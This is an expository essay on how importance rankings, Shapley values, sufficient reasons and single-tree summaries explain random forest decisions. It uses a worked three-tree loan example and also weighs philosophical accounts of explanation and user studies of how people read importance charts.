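- Tree C votes yes if income is over 50 and age is over 30.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Age | Tree A | Tree B | Tree C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 60 | 5 | 25 | yes | yes | no |
| Tom | 60 | 20 | 40 | yes | no | yes |

Both get the loan by two votes to one, but for different reasons. Maria's income and debt guarantee the votes of trees A and B, so she would get the loan at any age. Tom's income and age guarantee the votes of trees A and C, so he would get it with any amount of debt. A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, and that would no longer do so if any value were removed. Maria's only sufficient reason is her income and debt, and Tom's is his income and age. Debt should therefore rank above age for Maria and below it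 for Tom.

Suppose that half of all applicants meet each of the three conditions, independently, and that the model's decisions are always right. Shuffling income then raises the error rate by 37.5 percentage points, and shuffling either debt or age raises it by 12.5, so income ranks first and debt and age tie for second. The ranking fairly describes how much the model relies on each feature on average. But a reader couldn't tell from these three numbers that high income helps and high debt hurts, or that the thresholds are 50, 10 and 30. Nor could they tell that debt has its effect in a single step, or that it matters only for applicants aged 30 or under with incomes over 50.

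### Contributions along a path

Path-based contributions keep the direction of each feature's effect and the differences between cases. Palczewska, Palczewski and colleagues (2013), in *Interpreting random forest classification models using a feature contribution method*, start from the share of training cases at each node that belong to a given class. As a case moves down a tree, this share changes at every split, and the method credits the change to the feature used in the split:

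contribution of feature j = (1/T) Σ_trees Σ_{splits on j along the path} (share after − share before)

For the loan model, we can use the share of applicants each tree would approve instead of the training share. Both applicants start from 0.417, the average approval rate of the three trees, and end at 0.667, the share of trees that voted yes.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
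| Maria | +0.250 | +0.167 | −0.167 |
| Tom | +0.250 | −0.167 | +0.167 |

The calculation takes only one pass through each tree. In Palczewska and colleagues' version, the contributions add up to the share of votes only if every final group in every tree contains a single class. *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2021) points out that scikit-learn's forests average probabilities instead of counting votes, so for those forests the contributions always add up.

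Averaging over trees can still hide a feature's influence. Palczewska and colleagues built a forest of two trees from ten irises, and for one flower the trees voted for different species. Petal length determined both votes, but it pushed the trees in opposite directions by the same amount, so all of that flower's contributions were zero. The contributions also depend on the order of the splits. In a tree that computes the exclusive-or of two features, the feature used for the second split gets all the credit, as it does with impurity importance.

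### Partial dependence and interactions

Partial dependence plots, the curves of average output that Zhao and Hastie used, show the direction, threshold and shape of a feature's effect, which a ranking omits. In the loan model, the plot for debt is flat at a 50 percent approval rate for debts up to 10 and at 25 percent for debts above 10.

However, that drop of 25 points is an average. Crossing the threshold turns an approval into a rejection for a quarter of applicants and changes nothing for the rest. Drawing a separate line for each applicant would show this. For exclusive-or, the average plot is flat for both features, although changing either one always changes the output. The plots also take more computing than path contributions, because the model has to make a new prediction for every case at every point on the curve.

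Collaris, Vink and van Wijk (2018), in *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection*, tried both methods on a much larger model at the Dutch insurer Achmea, which combined 100 random forests of 500 trees each to detect fraud in sick leave insurance. The training data had 49 features and about 40,000 policies, of which 129 were labeled fraudulent. Most of the partial dependence curves were almost flat, even for individual policies, because the predictions depended on many features acting together. The features with the largest path contributions also differed from those with the most variable curves. Collaris and colleagues concluded that the model detected fraud in several ways, and that averaging over policies hides them.

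Interactions are hard to find because there are so many candidates. The 6,033 genes in Efron's prostate data form about 18 million pairs. Iterative random forests, a method by Sumanta Basu and colleagues, narrow the search by looking for features that often occur together on the same path. The method trains a series of forests, each of which favors the features that were important in the previous one. It then intersects randomly chosen paths to find sets of features that recur, and repeats the whole process on bootstrap samples to see which sets are stable. This requires training many forests, and the resulting list of features that work together doesn't include the form of the interaction.

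In the loan model, such a search could find the interaction between income and age, which share a path in tree C. It would miss the one between income and debt, because no tree uses both. That interaction comes from the majority vote: low debt can't change the decision for an applicant whose income makes trees A and C vote against them. To understand an ensemble's decisions, we therefore have to work out how the votes combine as well as read the paths.

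### Rules and single trees

Each path through a tree is a rule, such as "if income is over 50 and age is over 30, vote yes". A large forest has too many rules to read, so rule extraction methods select or simplify them. Collaris and colleagues collected the rule that each tree applied to a single policy. They generated artificial policies close to the real one, labeled them with the forest, and deleted conditions from the rules when doing so barely reduced accuracy. They then used a second forest to select the most useful rules. Five fraud experts preferred these rules to the feature charts, finding them clear and concise. But the rules only approximate the model near one policy, so the display also included a measure of how closely they matched it.

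SIRUS, by Bénard, Da Veiga, Scornet and Biau, produces a short list of rules for the whole dataset. It grows shallow trees and allows only a few thresholds per feature so that the same rules appear in many trees. It then keeps the most frequent rules. The list is a new predictor that people can read in full, rather than an exact account of an existing forest.

An exact account is possible in principle. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, look for the smallest single tree that makes the same decision as the ensemble for every possible input. For the loan model, that tree is:

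1. If income is 50 or less, reject.
2. Otherwise, if debt is under 10, approve.
3. Otherwise, approve if age is over 30 and reject if not.

This is shorter than the three original trees, and it shows that low debt and an age over 30 are alternatives. It leaves out only how each tree voted.

To find such a tree, the algorithm uses all the thresholds in the ensemble to divide the input space into boxes. The decision is constant within each box. The smallest depth needed for a region R is zero if all its boxes have the same decision, and otherwise

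depth(R) = 1 + min over splits of max(depth of left part, depth of right part)

The loan model has one threshold per feature, so it has only eight boxes. Ten features with ten thresholds each would produce about 26 billion. Vidal and colleagues prove that finding the smallest tree is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case. Even checking that a given tree matches the ensemble everywhere is NP-hard. Their algorithm still found optimal trees for many real datasets.

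They also prove that the single tree never needs to be deeper than the sum of the original trees' depths, and that some ensembles need all of that depth. For 100 trees of depth five, the limit is 500 levels. The limit on the number of final groups is much higher. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2024) describes a simple construction that attaches a copy of the second tree to every final group of the first, then a copy of the third to every final group of the result, and so on. With 100 trees of ten groups each, this could produce up to 10¹⁰⁰ groups. Vidal and colleagues report that real born-again trees are generally shallower than the worst case, but *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) notes that they contain many regions that don't help to classify samples.

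A less ambitious approach is to keep the ensemble but make it smaller. *Free Lunch in the Forest* (2024) removes trees from boosted ensembles without changing any prediction. Two methods from May 2026 remove more trees by guaranteeing the same predictions on only some inputs. *PINE* (2026) limits the guarantee to inputs that resemble the data. *PACE* (Akkerman, Guyard and colleagues, 2026) can also exempt inputs on which the original vote was close. It first creates new trees that could replace several old ones, then keeps as few trees as it can. A solver searches for inputs on which the old and new ensembles give different predictions, and PACE adjusts the weights until none remain in the guaranteed region.

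Akkerman and colleagues reason that equally accurate models often disagree about close cases, so preserving those decisions exactly may only preserve an arbitrary choice. That makes sense for someone who wants a compact model of the data. But an auditor may care most about the close cases, and a laboratory that mixes up blood samples needs to know what the model does with unusual inputs. The smaller ensemble may still be too large to read.

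### Finding a sufficient reason

It is usually much easier to be exact about one decision than about the whole model. Izza and Marques-Silva find sufficient reasons with a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. A basic version works as follows:

1. Write the trees and the vote as a formula, and add the requirement that the decision differs from the actual one.
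2. Fix all the features at the case's values. The formula then has no solution.
3. Free one feature. If there is still no solution, leave it free, because the decision doesn't need it. If there is a solution, fix the feature again.
4. Repeat step 3 for each of the other features.

For Maria, freeing debt can lead to a rejection, for example at a debt of 15, and so can freeing income, but freeing age never does. Both Maria's reason and Tom's apply to an applicant with an income of 60, a debt of 5 and an age of 40, and the order in which the program frees the features determines which reason it finds.

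Izza and Marques-Silva give a medical example in which three trees vote on heart disease. The patient has blocked arteries, poor circulation and chest pain, and weighs 70. Two of the trees vote yes, and one of them begins by testing circulation. Blocked arteries and chest pain are sufficient for the majority yes vote, because with those values both branches of the circulation test lead to a yes. Someone who traced the patient's path would report that the tree had used circulation, although it made no difference to the decision.

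For random forests, checking whether a set of values is a sufficient reason is D^P-complete. It requires showing that every input with those values gets the same decision, and that this would no longer hold if any one value were removed. According to *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021), determining whether there is a reason with at most k features belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder still. The basic procedure therefore finds a reason with no unnecessary values, but not always the shortest one.

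In practice the solver is fast. Izza and Marques-Silva tested forests of 100 trees, with depths of three to eight, on 32 datasets. On a laptop, the solver averaged under a second per case for all but three datasets. For a forest with 44,304 nodes that recognized 26 letters, it took 1.6 seconds on average and 6.9 seconds at most. The method was faster than Anchor, a popular program that searches for approximate rules, on 96 percent of the 8,746 cases.

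A sufficient reason has to hold for every possible value of the other features, including combinations that never occur. The earlier lender's model averages two nearly identical measures of income. If it approves a loan when the average is over 50, the reason for approving an applicant with an income of 60 has to include both measures, because the definition allows one to be 60 and the other zero. Such a reason describes the fitted function, and it may include features that the decision wouldn't need for any real applicant. It also isn't guaranteed to be short.

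### The logical objection to Shapley values

Huang and Marques-Silva use sufficient reasons as a standard for judging Shapley values. They call a feature relevant to a decision if it appears in at least one sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. They show that Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example of a small tree with two independent features, X1 and X2, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. If X1 is 1, the tree returns 1. If X1 is 0, it returns 1.5 when X2 is 1 and −0.5 when X2 is 0. When both features are 1, the tree returns 1, and X1 = 1 alone guarantees that output. Yet the Shapley value of X1 is 0, and that of X2 is 0.25.

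The average output is 0.75. Learning X1 first raises the expected output to 1, but learning it after X2 lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1, so the average change from learning X1 is 0. Learning X2 first raises the expected output by 0.5, and learning it second changes nothing, so the average change from learning X2 is 0.25.

To see how common this is, Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features. In 62 percent of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input, and in 12 percent, a relevant feature had a Shapley value of zero for at least one input. One bad input out of 16 was enough to count a function, so these figures overstate how often a user would see the problem. Their test on decision trees trained on six datasets is a better guide. The share of inputs with at least one such reversal ranged from 3 to 59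 percent. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such functions exist for any number of features, and *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) describes a tree in which an irrelevant feature has the largest Shapley value.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) anticipates the objection that these are toy examples and answers that the sheer number of counterexamples is evidence enough. The counterexamples show that reversals can happen, but not how often they happen in large ensembles. Létoffé and colleagues quote another defense, that SHAP has contributed to discoveries in many fields and that the original paper has more than 34,000 citations. They respond, fairly, that "rigor cannot be established by popularity".

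The more serious reply is that the two methods measure different things. In the loan model, Maria's age is irrelevant to her approval but has a Shapley value of −0.08, because being 25 lowers her expected chance of approval from 37.5 to 25 percent if we know nothing else about her. The negative value is correct because her age did count against her, even though it didn't matter in the end. Létoffé and colleagues call scores misleading whenever they disagree with relevance, so by that definition any score with a different purpose can mislead. But their objection holds against anyone who takes a Shapley value of zero to mean that a feature had no part in the decision.

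Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, blame the expected prediction that SHAP feeds into Shapley's formula. They keep the formula but replace the expected prediction with 1 if the known features are sufficient for the decision and 0 if they are not.

| Applicant | Version | Income | Debt | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | Usual | 0.42 | 0.29 | −0.08 |
| Maria | Logical | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
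| Tom | Usual | 0.42 | −0.08 | 0.29 |
| Tom | Logical | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The logical version matches the sufficient reasons exactly. However, its values are never negative, so it can't show that Maria's age counted against her.

*Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple kinds of classifier, so no score that respects relevance can be fast to compute in general. For complex models, the practical version checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs, so a set of features can pass just because the sample contains no counterexample.

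Létoffé and colleagues compared this practical version with SHAP on boosted trees for three datasets. It took 2 to 5 seconds on average, against 7 to 28 for SHAP, but they ran SHAP's general-purpose methods rather than the faster TreeSHAP. The two rankings had little in common, with an average overlap between 0.05 and 0.43 on a scale where 1 means the top features match perfectly. This confirms that the scores measure different things but doesn't show which is more useful.

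### Does a large ensemble need a ranking?

A defender of rankings could say that the alternatives work for three trees but not for three hundred. The full trace of a decision is accurate but too long for anyone to read. The Achmea model contains 1.3 million splits, and tracing a single policy means following a path through each of its 50,000 trees. Any explanation a fraud investigator could use has to leave out nearly all of this.

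This is a good argument for having a summary, but not for making that summary a ranking. The single tree for the loan model is also a summary, and it reproduces every decision the model makes. When no such tree is small enough to read, a sufficient reason can still explain a single decision exactly, and a partial dependence plot can show where a threshold lies.

A short summary isn't necessarily informative either. Günther and colleagues proved their negative result about SHAP for decision trees that can be any depth, but SHAP explanations become informative if the trees are known to be shallow. The researchers suggest that developers either disclose how simple the model is or provide explanations that hold for a whole region around a case. Maria's reason can hold for a whole region if the lender includes the thresholds, because it then covers every applicant with an income over 50 and a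 debt under 10.

A ranking is most useful at the start of an investigation. An analyst with 49 features can reasonably examine the highest-ranked ones first, then plot their effects and test specific changes on the model. But features that matter in only a few cases may rank low. If only 1 percent of the lender's applicants were 30 or under, shuffling debt would hardly change the error rate, but debt would still decide the outcome for every young applicant with an income over 50.

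## Does a ranking meet any philosophical account of explanation?

An importance ranking leaves out nearly everything about how an ensemble reaches a decision, but every explanation leaves something out. Whether a ranking explains anything depends on what an explanation must include, which philosophers of science have debated for decades. It also depends on whether we want to explain, for example, why a model predicted that a patient would die or why the patient died.

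Machine learning researchers often treat a list of feature scores as an explanation by definition. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines a local feature attribution explanation as a list of numbers, one per feature, each estimating how important that feature is for a prediction. Any such list counts as an explanation under this definition, even if its scores are inaccurate, whereas the philosophical accounts require more.

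### Statistical relevance

The account closest to a ranking comes from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, was replying to Carl Hempel, who thought that an explanation is an argument showing that an event was to be expected. Salmon's counterexample was a man who regularly takes his wife's birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Every man who takes the pills avoids pregnancy, so the argument is valid, but the pills make no difference. Salmon concluded that explanatory facts must be relevant to the event's probability. To explain why a member of some class has a property, we need to:

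1. Divide the class into groups so that no further division would change the probability of the property within any group.
2. State the probability in each group.
3. Say which group the case belongs to.

Salmon's account almost describes a decision tree. Efron's tree for newborns has eight groups, each with its own death rate. But Salmon also requires that no unmeasured factor divide a group further, which a fitted tree can't guarantee.

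The mathematics is similar too. Salmon measured how much a division achieves with

degree of inhomogeneity = 4 × average of (p − pᵢ)²

where p is the overall probability and pᵢ is the probability in the case's own group. The average is the variance of the group probabilities. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is also the total drop in variance from the top of a tree to its final groups, so the tree's impurity scores add up to a quarter of Salmon's measure. A ranking divides that total among the features and throws away the groups and their probabilities, which were what Salmon considered the explanation.

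The statistician Cosma Shalizi restates the account in terms of predictive variables. A variable is irrelevant if we can change it without moving the case to a different group, and it may be irrelevant only when the other variables have certain values. In the three-tree loan model, age is irrelevant to Maria's approval, given her income and debt, but not to Tom's. A ranking cannot show this difference between cases because it gives each feature one score for the whole model.

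### The barometer problem

A falling barometer makes a storm more likely, but it doesn't explain the storm. Michael Scriven used this example against the idea that correlation is enough, and Salmon's answer was a relation called screening off. D screens off C from B if

P(B | C and D) = P(B | D) ≠ P(B | C)

Salmon's rule was to drop any factor that another one screens off. For example, once we know that the air pressure has dropped over a wide area, the barometer reading adds no information about the chance of a storm.

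In the running example, X1 screens off X2 from Y. Suppose X1 is the air pressure and X2 the barometer reading. Refit importance then gives the barometer zero, as Salmon's rule requires, whereas the importance of each feature alone gives it 0.81. But refit importance gives the barometer zero only if someone has recorded the pressure. Otherwise the barometer ranks first, since it is the only predictor left. In 1971 Salmon granted such "symptomatic" explanations some value, provided we don't know that we are dealing with symptoms.

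Effects of the outcome are harder to exclude. Salmon imagined two actors who fall ill after eating the same spoiled food, so the theater cancels their performance. The spoiled food doesn't screen off the cancellation, because the cancellation is further evidence that both actors are ill. To exclude the cancellation, Salmon had to suppose that someone experiments, by putting on the play with substitutes or canceling it when nobody is sick. A ranking computed from ordinary records lacks such experiments, which is how H, an effect of the outcome in Vowels's simulation, could receive nearly all of the forest's importance.

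Near the end of the 1971 paper, Salmon asked, "What more could one ask of an explanation?" He gave part of the answer in *Why Ask, "Why?"?* (1978). He no longer believed that a collection of relevant factors was a complete explanation, "or much of anything in the way of an explanation". Correlations themselves need explaining. Long before Newton, sailors knew that the tides follow the moon, but they rightly thought they didn't understand why. A soldier's distance from an atomic test is relevant to his chance of leukemia, but an explanation of the disease must also include the radiation that traveled from the bomb and damaged his cells.

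Salmon called such connections causal processes, and distinguished them by their ability to carry a mark. A car that scrapes a wall keeps the scratch, but if the car's shadow bends as it crosses the wall, the shadow returns to its old shape as soon as it has passed.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wesley Salmon*, the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock objected that causal processes alone can't show which properties matter, because a billiard ball carries a spot of blue chalk just as it carries momentum. Salmon replied in 1997 that an explanation needs both statistical relevance and causal processes. A ranking that tracks association could therefore contribute to an explanation of the outcome. On its own, though, it doesn't meet even the account that Salmon gave up, because it omits the groups and their probabilities.

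Statistical relevance is also a poor guide to which features a model uses. Suppose X2 is an exact copy of X1, and the fitted function uses only X1. The value of either feature is enough to determine the output, and neither screens off the other, so statistical relevance can't distinguish the feature the function uses from its copy. Changing the two inputs separately would show that only X1 affects the output.

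### What would have happened otherwise

James Woodward built an account of explanation on this kind of change. For Woodward (2000), explanatory relationships are those we could use for manipulation and control in principle, even if not in practice, because they let us work out how one variable would change if we changed others. According to Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's "Variables Problem"*, the basic idea is that causal information explains because it answers "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions.

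A model's output suits this account unusually well because anyone with the software can set the model's inputs. Permutation importance sets them by shuffling a feature's values. A positive score shows that at least some changes to the feature would change the output, but not which changes, or whether they would raise or lower it. The table gives three functions of X1, where X1 has a standard normal distribution and each function is the best possible predictor of its own outcome.

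| The function returns | Permutation importance of X1 | Output when X1 goes from 0.5 to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 2 | rises by 1 |
| −X1 | 2 | falls by 1 |
| 1 if X1 is positive, −1 if not | 2 | stays the same |

The score gives limited interventionist information about the model. We learn that the output depends on X1 and roughly how strongly, but not the shape of that dependence. A partial dependence plot would distinguish all three functions.

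Sarpong and Commey take a stricter view. They argue that most attribution methods compute associations, which become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that people rarely state those assumptions. They are right about effects in the world and about observational Shapley values. Their view seems too strict for permutation importance and interventional Shapley values when these are used to describe the model, because we can set a model's inputs without assuming anything about how the data arose.

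The same scores give no interventionist information about the outcome unless an experiment or a causal graph supports that reading. The three causal stories about salt, home readings and infection all produce the same ranking, but an intervention would have different effects in each.

A ranking is simpler than the full model, but Woodward's early account doesn't seem to make it a better explanation for that reason. Franklin-Hall argues that the account allows high-level explanations to be correct but apparently gives no grounds for ever calling them better than detailed ones. If we judge an explanation by how many what-if questions it answers, the full model is far better than a ranking, so a defense of rankings based on simplicity has to rest on a different account.

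### Parts and their organization

In 2000 the philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver proposed that explaining something means describing its mechanism. A mechanism consists of entities and activities, organized so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to a final one. In an ensemble, the entities are the splits and trees, the activities are sorting cases and voting, and the organization is the order of the splits and the rule for combining votes.

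A ranking contains none of these. It lists features, which are the mechanism's inputs. Impurity importance comes closest, because the program calculates it from the actual splits, but adding up the drops in impurity loses where each split was and which trees contained it.

On this account, two models with identical outputs can need different explanations. The two exclusive-or trees compute the same function but split on the features in opposite orders, so they are different mechanisms. Someone who asks only how outputs respond to inputs should give both trees the same explanation, so implementation invariance seems like an obvious requirement for an importance score. A mechanist has no reason to insist on it. A mechanist would instead object that the impurity importance scores of 0 and 0.25 depend on the order of the splits but do not describe that order.

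A mechanistic explanation of a death from hepatitis would describe, among other things, how a damaged liver makes less albumin and how fluid then collects in the abdomen (ascites). Breiman's forest ranked ascites and albumin highest, so the ranking might have helped a researcher decide where to look. But it doesn't describe how either one is connected to the liver, which the researcher would have to learn from another source.

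### Answers to why-questions

Pragmatic accounts begin with the person who wants something explained. *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, part of Salmon's history of the subject, describes Sylvain Bromberger's contrast between asking how high Mount Kilimanjaro is and asking why kettles hum just before the water boils. Someone who knows neither answer can still list possible heights for the mountain, but may be unable to think of any answer to the second question that isn't obviously wrong. Only the second question is a request for an explanation. Asking which planet is hottest isn't a request for an explanation either, because we already know the candidates.

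By Bromberger's test, a ranking gives information but does not explain. "Which feature matters most?" is like the question about planets, because the possible answers are already listed as the columns of the dataset. Each score is a measurement, like the height of a mountain.

A measurement can still help answer a why-question. Bas van Fraassen holds that every explanation answers such a question, as Salmon notes in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*. Suppose a laboratory mixes up its samples for X1, and a hospital asks why its model's average error rose from 1 to 3 that week. The mix-up and the permutation importance of X1 together give a good answer. The scores also explain why a mix-up of X2 would have done no harm. But they don't explain why the model put a particular patient in the high-risk group.

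A useful answer can still be false. Van Fraassen argues in *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology* that if a theory answers the questions we care about, we have a reason to use it but not a reason to believe it. The same applies to a ranking that its readers find satisfying.

Some philosophers would rather make understanding the goal. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that attempts to explain a model have no clear aim without a prior idea of what it means to understand one. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose treating understanding as a set of abilities. Whether a ranking counts as an explanation would then depend on what people can do after reading it, which experiments with users could test.

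### Rudin's objection

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known attack on explanations of complex models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), where she writes that such explanations "must be wrong". An explanation that matched the model perfectly would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. One that matches it 90 percent of the time is wrong the other 10 percent, and the user doesn't know when.

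This argument holds for explanations in Rudin's sense, where an explanation is a second model that imitates the first. A permutation score is a statement about the original model rather than an imitation of it, and it can be exactly true. More generally, an explanation can be incomplete without being false. Maria's sufficient reason for getting a loan is correct even though it can't reproduce the rest of the model's decisions.

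Rudin also argues that an imitation of a model can match its predictions while using different features. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race. An imitation might predict equally well with a rule based on race. The resulting explanation would be that the model predicts a defendant's rearrest "because they are black", although the model never uses race. Rudin thinks the news organization ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin argues that many so-called explanations are really "summary statistics of predictions" and should be called that.

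That description fits observational Shapley values, which can assign importance to a feature the model ignores. It fits interventional Shapley values and permutation importance less well, because they summarize how the model's output changes when someone changes its inputs.

Rudin also complains that an explanation can leave out so much that it makes no sense. Her example is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that a neural network responds to. For one photograph of a dog, the map for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". It showed which parts of the image the network used but not how it used them. Permutation importance has the same problem, since it gives all three functions an importance of 2 and doesn't show how they differ.

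### Useful falsehoods

Scientists often use idealizations, which are deliberate simplifications that help people understand. The ideal gas law, for example, assumes that gas particles don't interact. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends explanations of black-box models on the same grounds. He argues that feature importance methods are minimalist idealizations, which highlight the factors that make a difference by distorting only those that don't.

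Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that being false does not by itself disqualify an explanation, but doubts that current methods succeed as idealizations. Her example of a failed idealization is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, it assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometers, while nitrogen from farms could travel much farther. Unlike the ideal gas law, this simplification distorted something that mattered, because it put too much of the blame on farms, and it was later removed.

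Sullivan suggests rules for telling the two kinds of case apart. One requires the explanation to give the same output as the model for every input. She reports that the best method in one study reached only about 85 percent agreement with the model. A ranking for a whole model can't be tested this way because it makes no predictions.

Another rule, called elimination, suits rankings better. If we remove the features that the explanation marks as irrelevant, the decision should stay the same. Sullivan knew of no experiment that captured this rule. For tree ensembles, though, the solver that finds sufficient reasons can apply a strict version by freeing a feature. The results below show what happens when we free the feature whose Shapley value is closest to zero in each of three cases from the previous section.

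| Case | Feature freed | Its Shapley value | Can the output change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria's loan | age | −0.08 | no |
| Tom's loan | debt | −0.08 | no |
| Létoffé and colleagues' tree, both features 1 | X1 | 0 | yes, from 1 to 1.5 |

In the last case, X1 guarantees the output, so the idealization removed the feature it should have kept. Fleisher's defense therefore works for only some decisions. As Sullivan notes, a rule like this has to be tested on each decision separately. She also considers a weaker rule that only has to hold with high probability, and thinks it might be enough for a developer looking for bugs but not for someone who wants the actual reason for a decision.

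Sullivan also suggests combining methods rather than expecting one to do everything. Chemists use two models of chemical bonds whose assumptions contradict each other, because each captures something the other misses. An analyst could similarly combine a ranking with partial dependence plots and sufficient reasons. She warns that there is no agreed way to weigh conflicting methods, and that several explanations at once can confuse people. Still, combining methods seems the most promising defense of rankings, since analysts would then need a ranking only for the question it was designed to address.

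### Is a ranking a partial explanation?

A natural compromise is to say that a ranking explains part of what a model does. Hempel accepted that explanations often leave out what everyone knows. Someone who says a car's radiator burst because the car was left outside without antifreeze on a freezing night doesn't need to add that water expands when it freezes, because listeners fill that in correctly.

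People also guess at what a ranking omits, and they can guess wrong. In the pneumonia study that Zhao and Hastie recount, a model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. A doctor who saw asthma high in that model's ranking would naturally assume that it raised the predicted risk. The ranking would not reveal the mistake, but a single plot of the predicted risk with and without asthma would.

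Physicists know when the ideal gas law fails, such as at high pressure, and they have other equations for those cases. To see what errors a ranking permits, suppose the lender truthfully tells every rejected applicant that income is the most important feature in its model. As before, half of all applicants meet each of the three conditions, and the conditions are independent.

| Rejected applicants | Share of rejections | Would a high enough income alone get them the loan? |
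|---|---|---|
| Low income, but low debt or age over 30 | 60% | yes |
| Low income, high debt, age 30 or under | 20% | no |
| High income, high debt, age 30 or under | 20% | no, they already have it |

A rejected applicant who blamed income, and expected a higher income to reverse the decision, would be wrong 40 percent of the time. Shapley values for each applicant would remove half of these errors. In the last group they are 0.21 for income and −0.29 each for debt and age, which correctly indicates that income was not the obstacle. In the middle group they are −0.21 for income and −0.08 each for debt and age. Income still looks like the main obstacle, but these applicants also need to have lower debt or be over 30, and they cannot learn from any single feature's score that two things have to change.

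The lender can find this error in seconds by rerunning the model with a higher income. An applicant who has only the scores would discover it only after earning the extra money, reapplying and being turned down.

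## What do readers take from a ranking, and does it satisfy the law?

Researchers have tested how people read importance scores. Most of the tests used small samples, and few used tree ensembles.

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company some census data, a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000, and a tool for interpreting it. Five used SHAP with a boosted tree ensemble, and six used a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. The researchers had planted problems in the data, such as changing the ages of 10 percent of the high earners to 38 and including education twice, as a category and as a number, so that the two versions shared the importance. Four of the 11 noticed something odd about age, and three noticed the duplicate. Participants still rated their understanding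 of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average, and one reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. When asked what the score on the overall importance chart represented, 1.9 percent described it accurately and another 1.9 percent were partly right. About half of the rest repeated the axis title, and the others got it wrong. This was a demanding test, since people can use a chart sensibly without being able to define its axis.

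For about half of the participants, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared at the top. These participants were less confident in the model than the others, but about as confident that the explanations were reasonable and about as willing to deploy the model. More experienced participants read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model.

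### What lay readers add to the chart

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The models predicted the risk of a chronic disease from seven measurements, and each participant saw four kinds of explanation. For each kind, they judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. Only one of the two could be inferred from the explanation. With an importance chart, for instance, a participant might judge whether raising someone's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk. The chart doesn't show this because importance scores don't indicate whether a measurement raises or lowers the prediction.

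| Explanation | Correct about what it shows | Correct about what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Importance chart | 68% | about 20% |
| Map of predictions for two features | 85% | about 24% |
| Counterfactual ("had your glucose been 150…") | 53% | 39% |
| The full model | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures are calculated from the paper's regression coefficients. Guessing at random among the three answers would have been right 33 percent of the time, so people did worse than chance at recognizing what an importance chart leaves out. People who answered incorrectly were also more confident than those who answered correctly.

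Some of these mistakes may have come from people's existing beliefs about weight and diabetes, not from the chart. The experiment used single trees and logistic regressions rather than ensembles, but a bar chart of importance looks the same whatever the model. The experiment also had no group without an explanation, so the results don't show whether a ranking helps people predict a model's output. A ranking could help them guess which inputs to change, but not which way the output would move.

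### Do readers infer causes?

The best evidence on causal beliefs comes from research on counterfactual explanations, not rankings. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. They considered nine features, including having an advanced degree, owning an office plant and renting a penthouse. One group saw only the features. A second group also learned that an AI system used them and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group got the same information as the second, plus a counterfactual explanation for each feature. For example, they were told that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

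The third group was more willing than the others to recommend that Tom acquire the features. But it did not rate them as more predictive of salary than the second group did, so the explanations seem to have changed beliefs about causes specifically. The effect was fairly small, and it was not significant for education and job sector, which people already thought affected salary.

A second experiment with 271 people found the same effect and tested a warning. Half of the participants read that features correlated with higher salaries do not necessarily cause them, and those of them who knew about the AI system also read that such systems learn correlations. The warning reduced the third group's recommendations to about the level of the second group's. It had its own page and appeared again before the questions, so a sentence in a paper's limitations section might have a much smaller effect.

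This second experiment also comes closer to testing a ranking. Among people who saw no warning, those told only that an AI system used the features recommended them more than those told nothing about one. The first experiment found no such difference, so the evidence is mixed, but it suggests that some readers may treat a feature as a cause just because a model uses it.

Misplaced attention may also affect real decisions. In a field experiment at a public employment service, counselors used a boosted tree model to predict who would stay unemployed long-term, and some also saw SHAP values. Those who saw them made worse decisions when the display included a feature that conflicted with their prior beliefs. The researchers think the display drew attention to that feature and away from other relevant ones.

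### Causal language in published research

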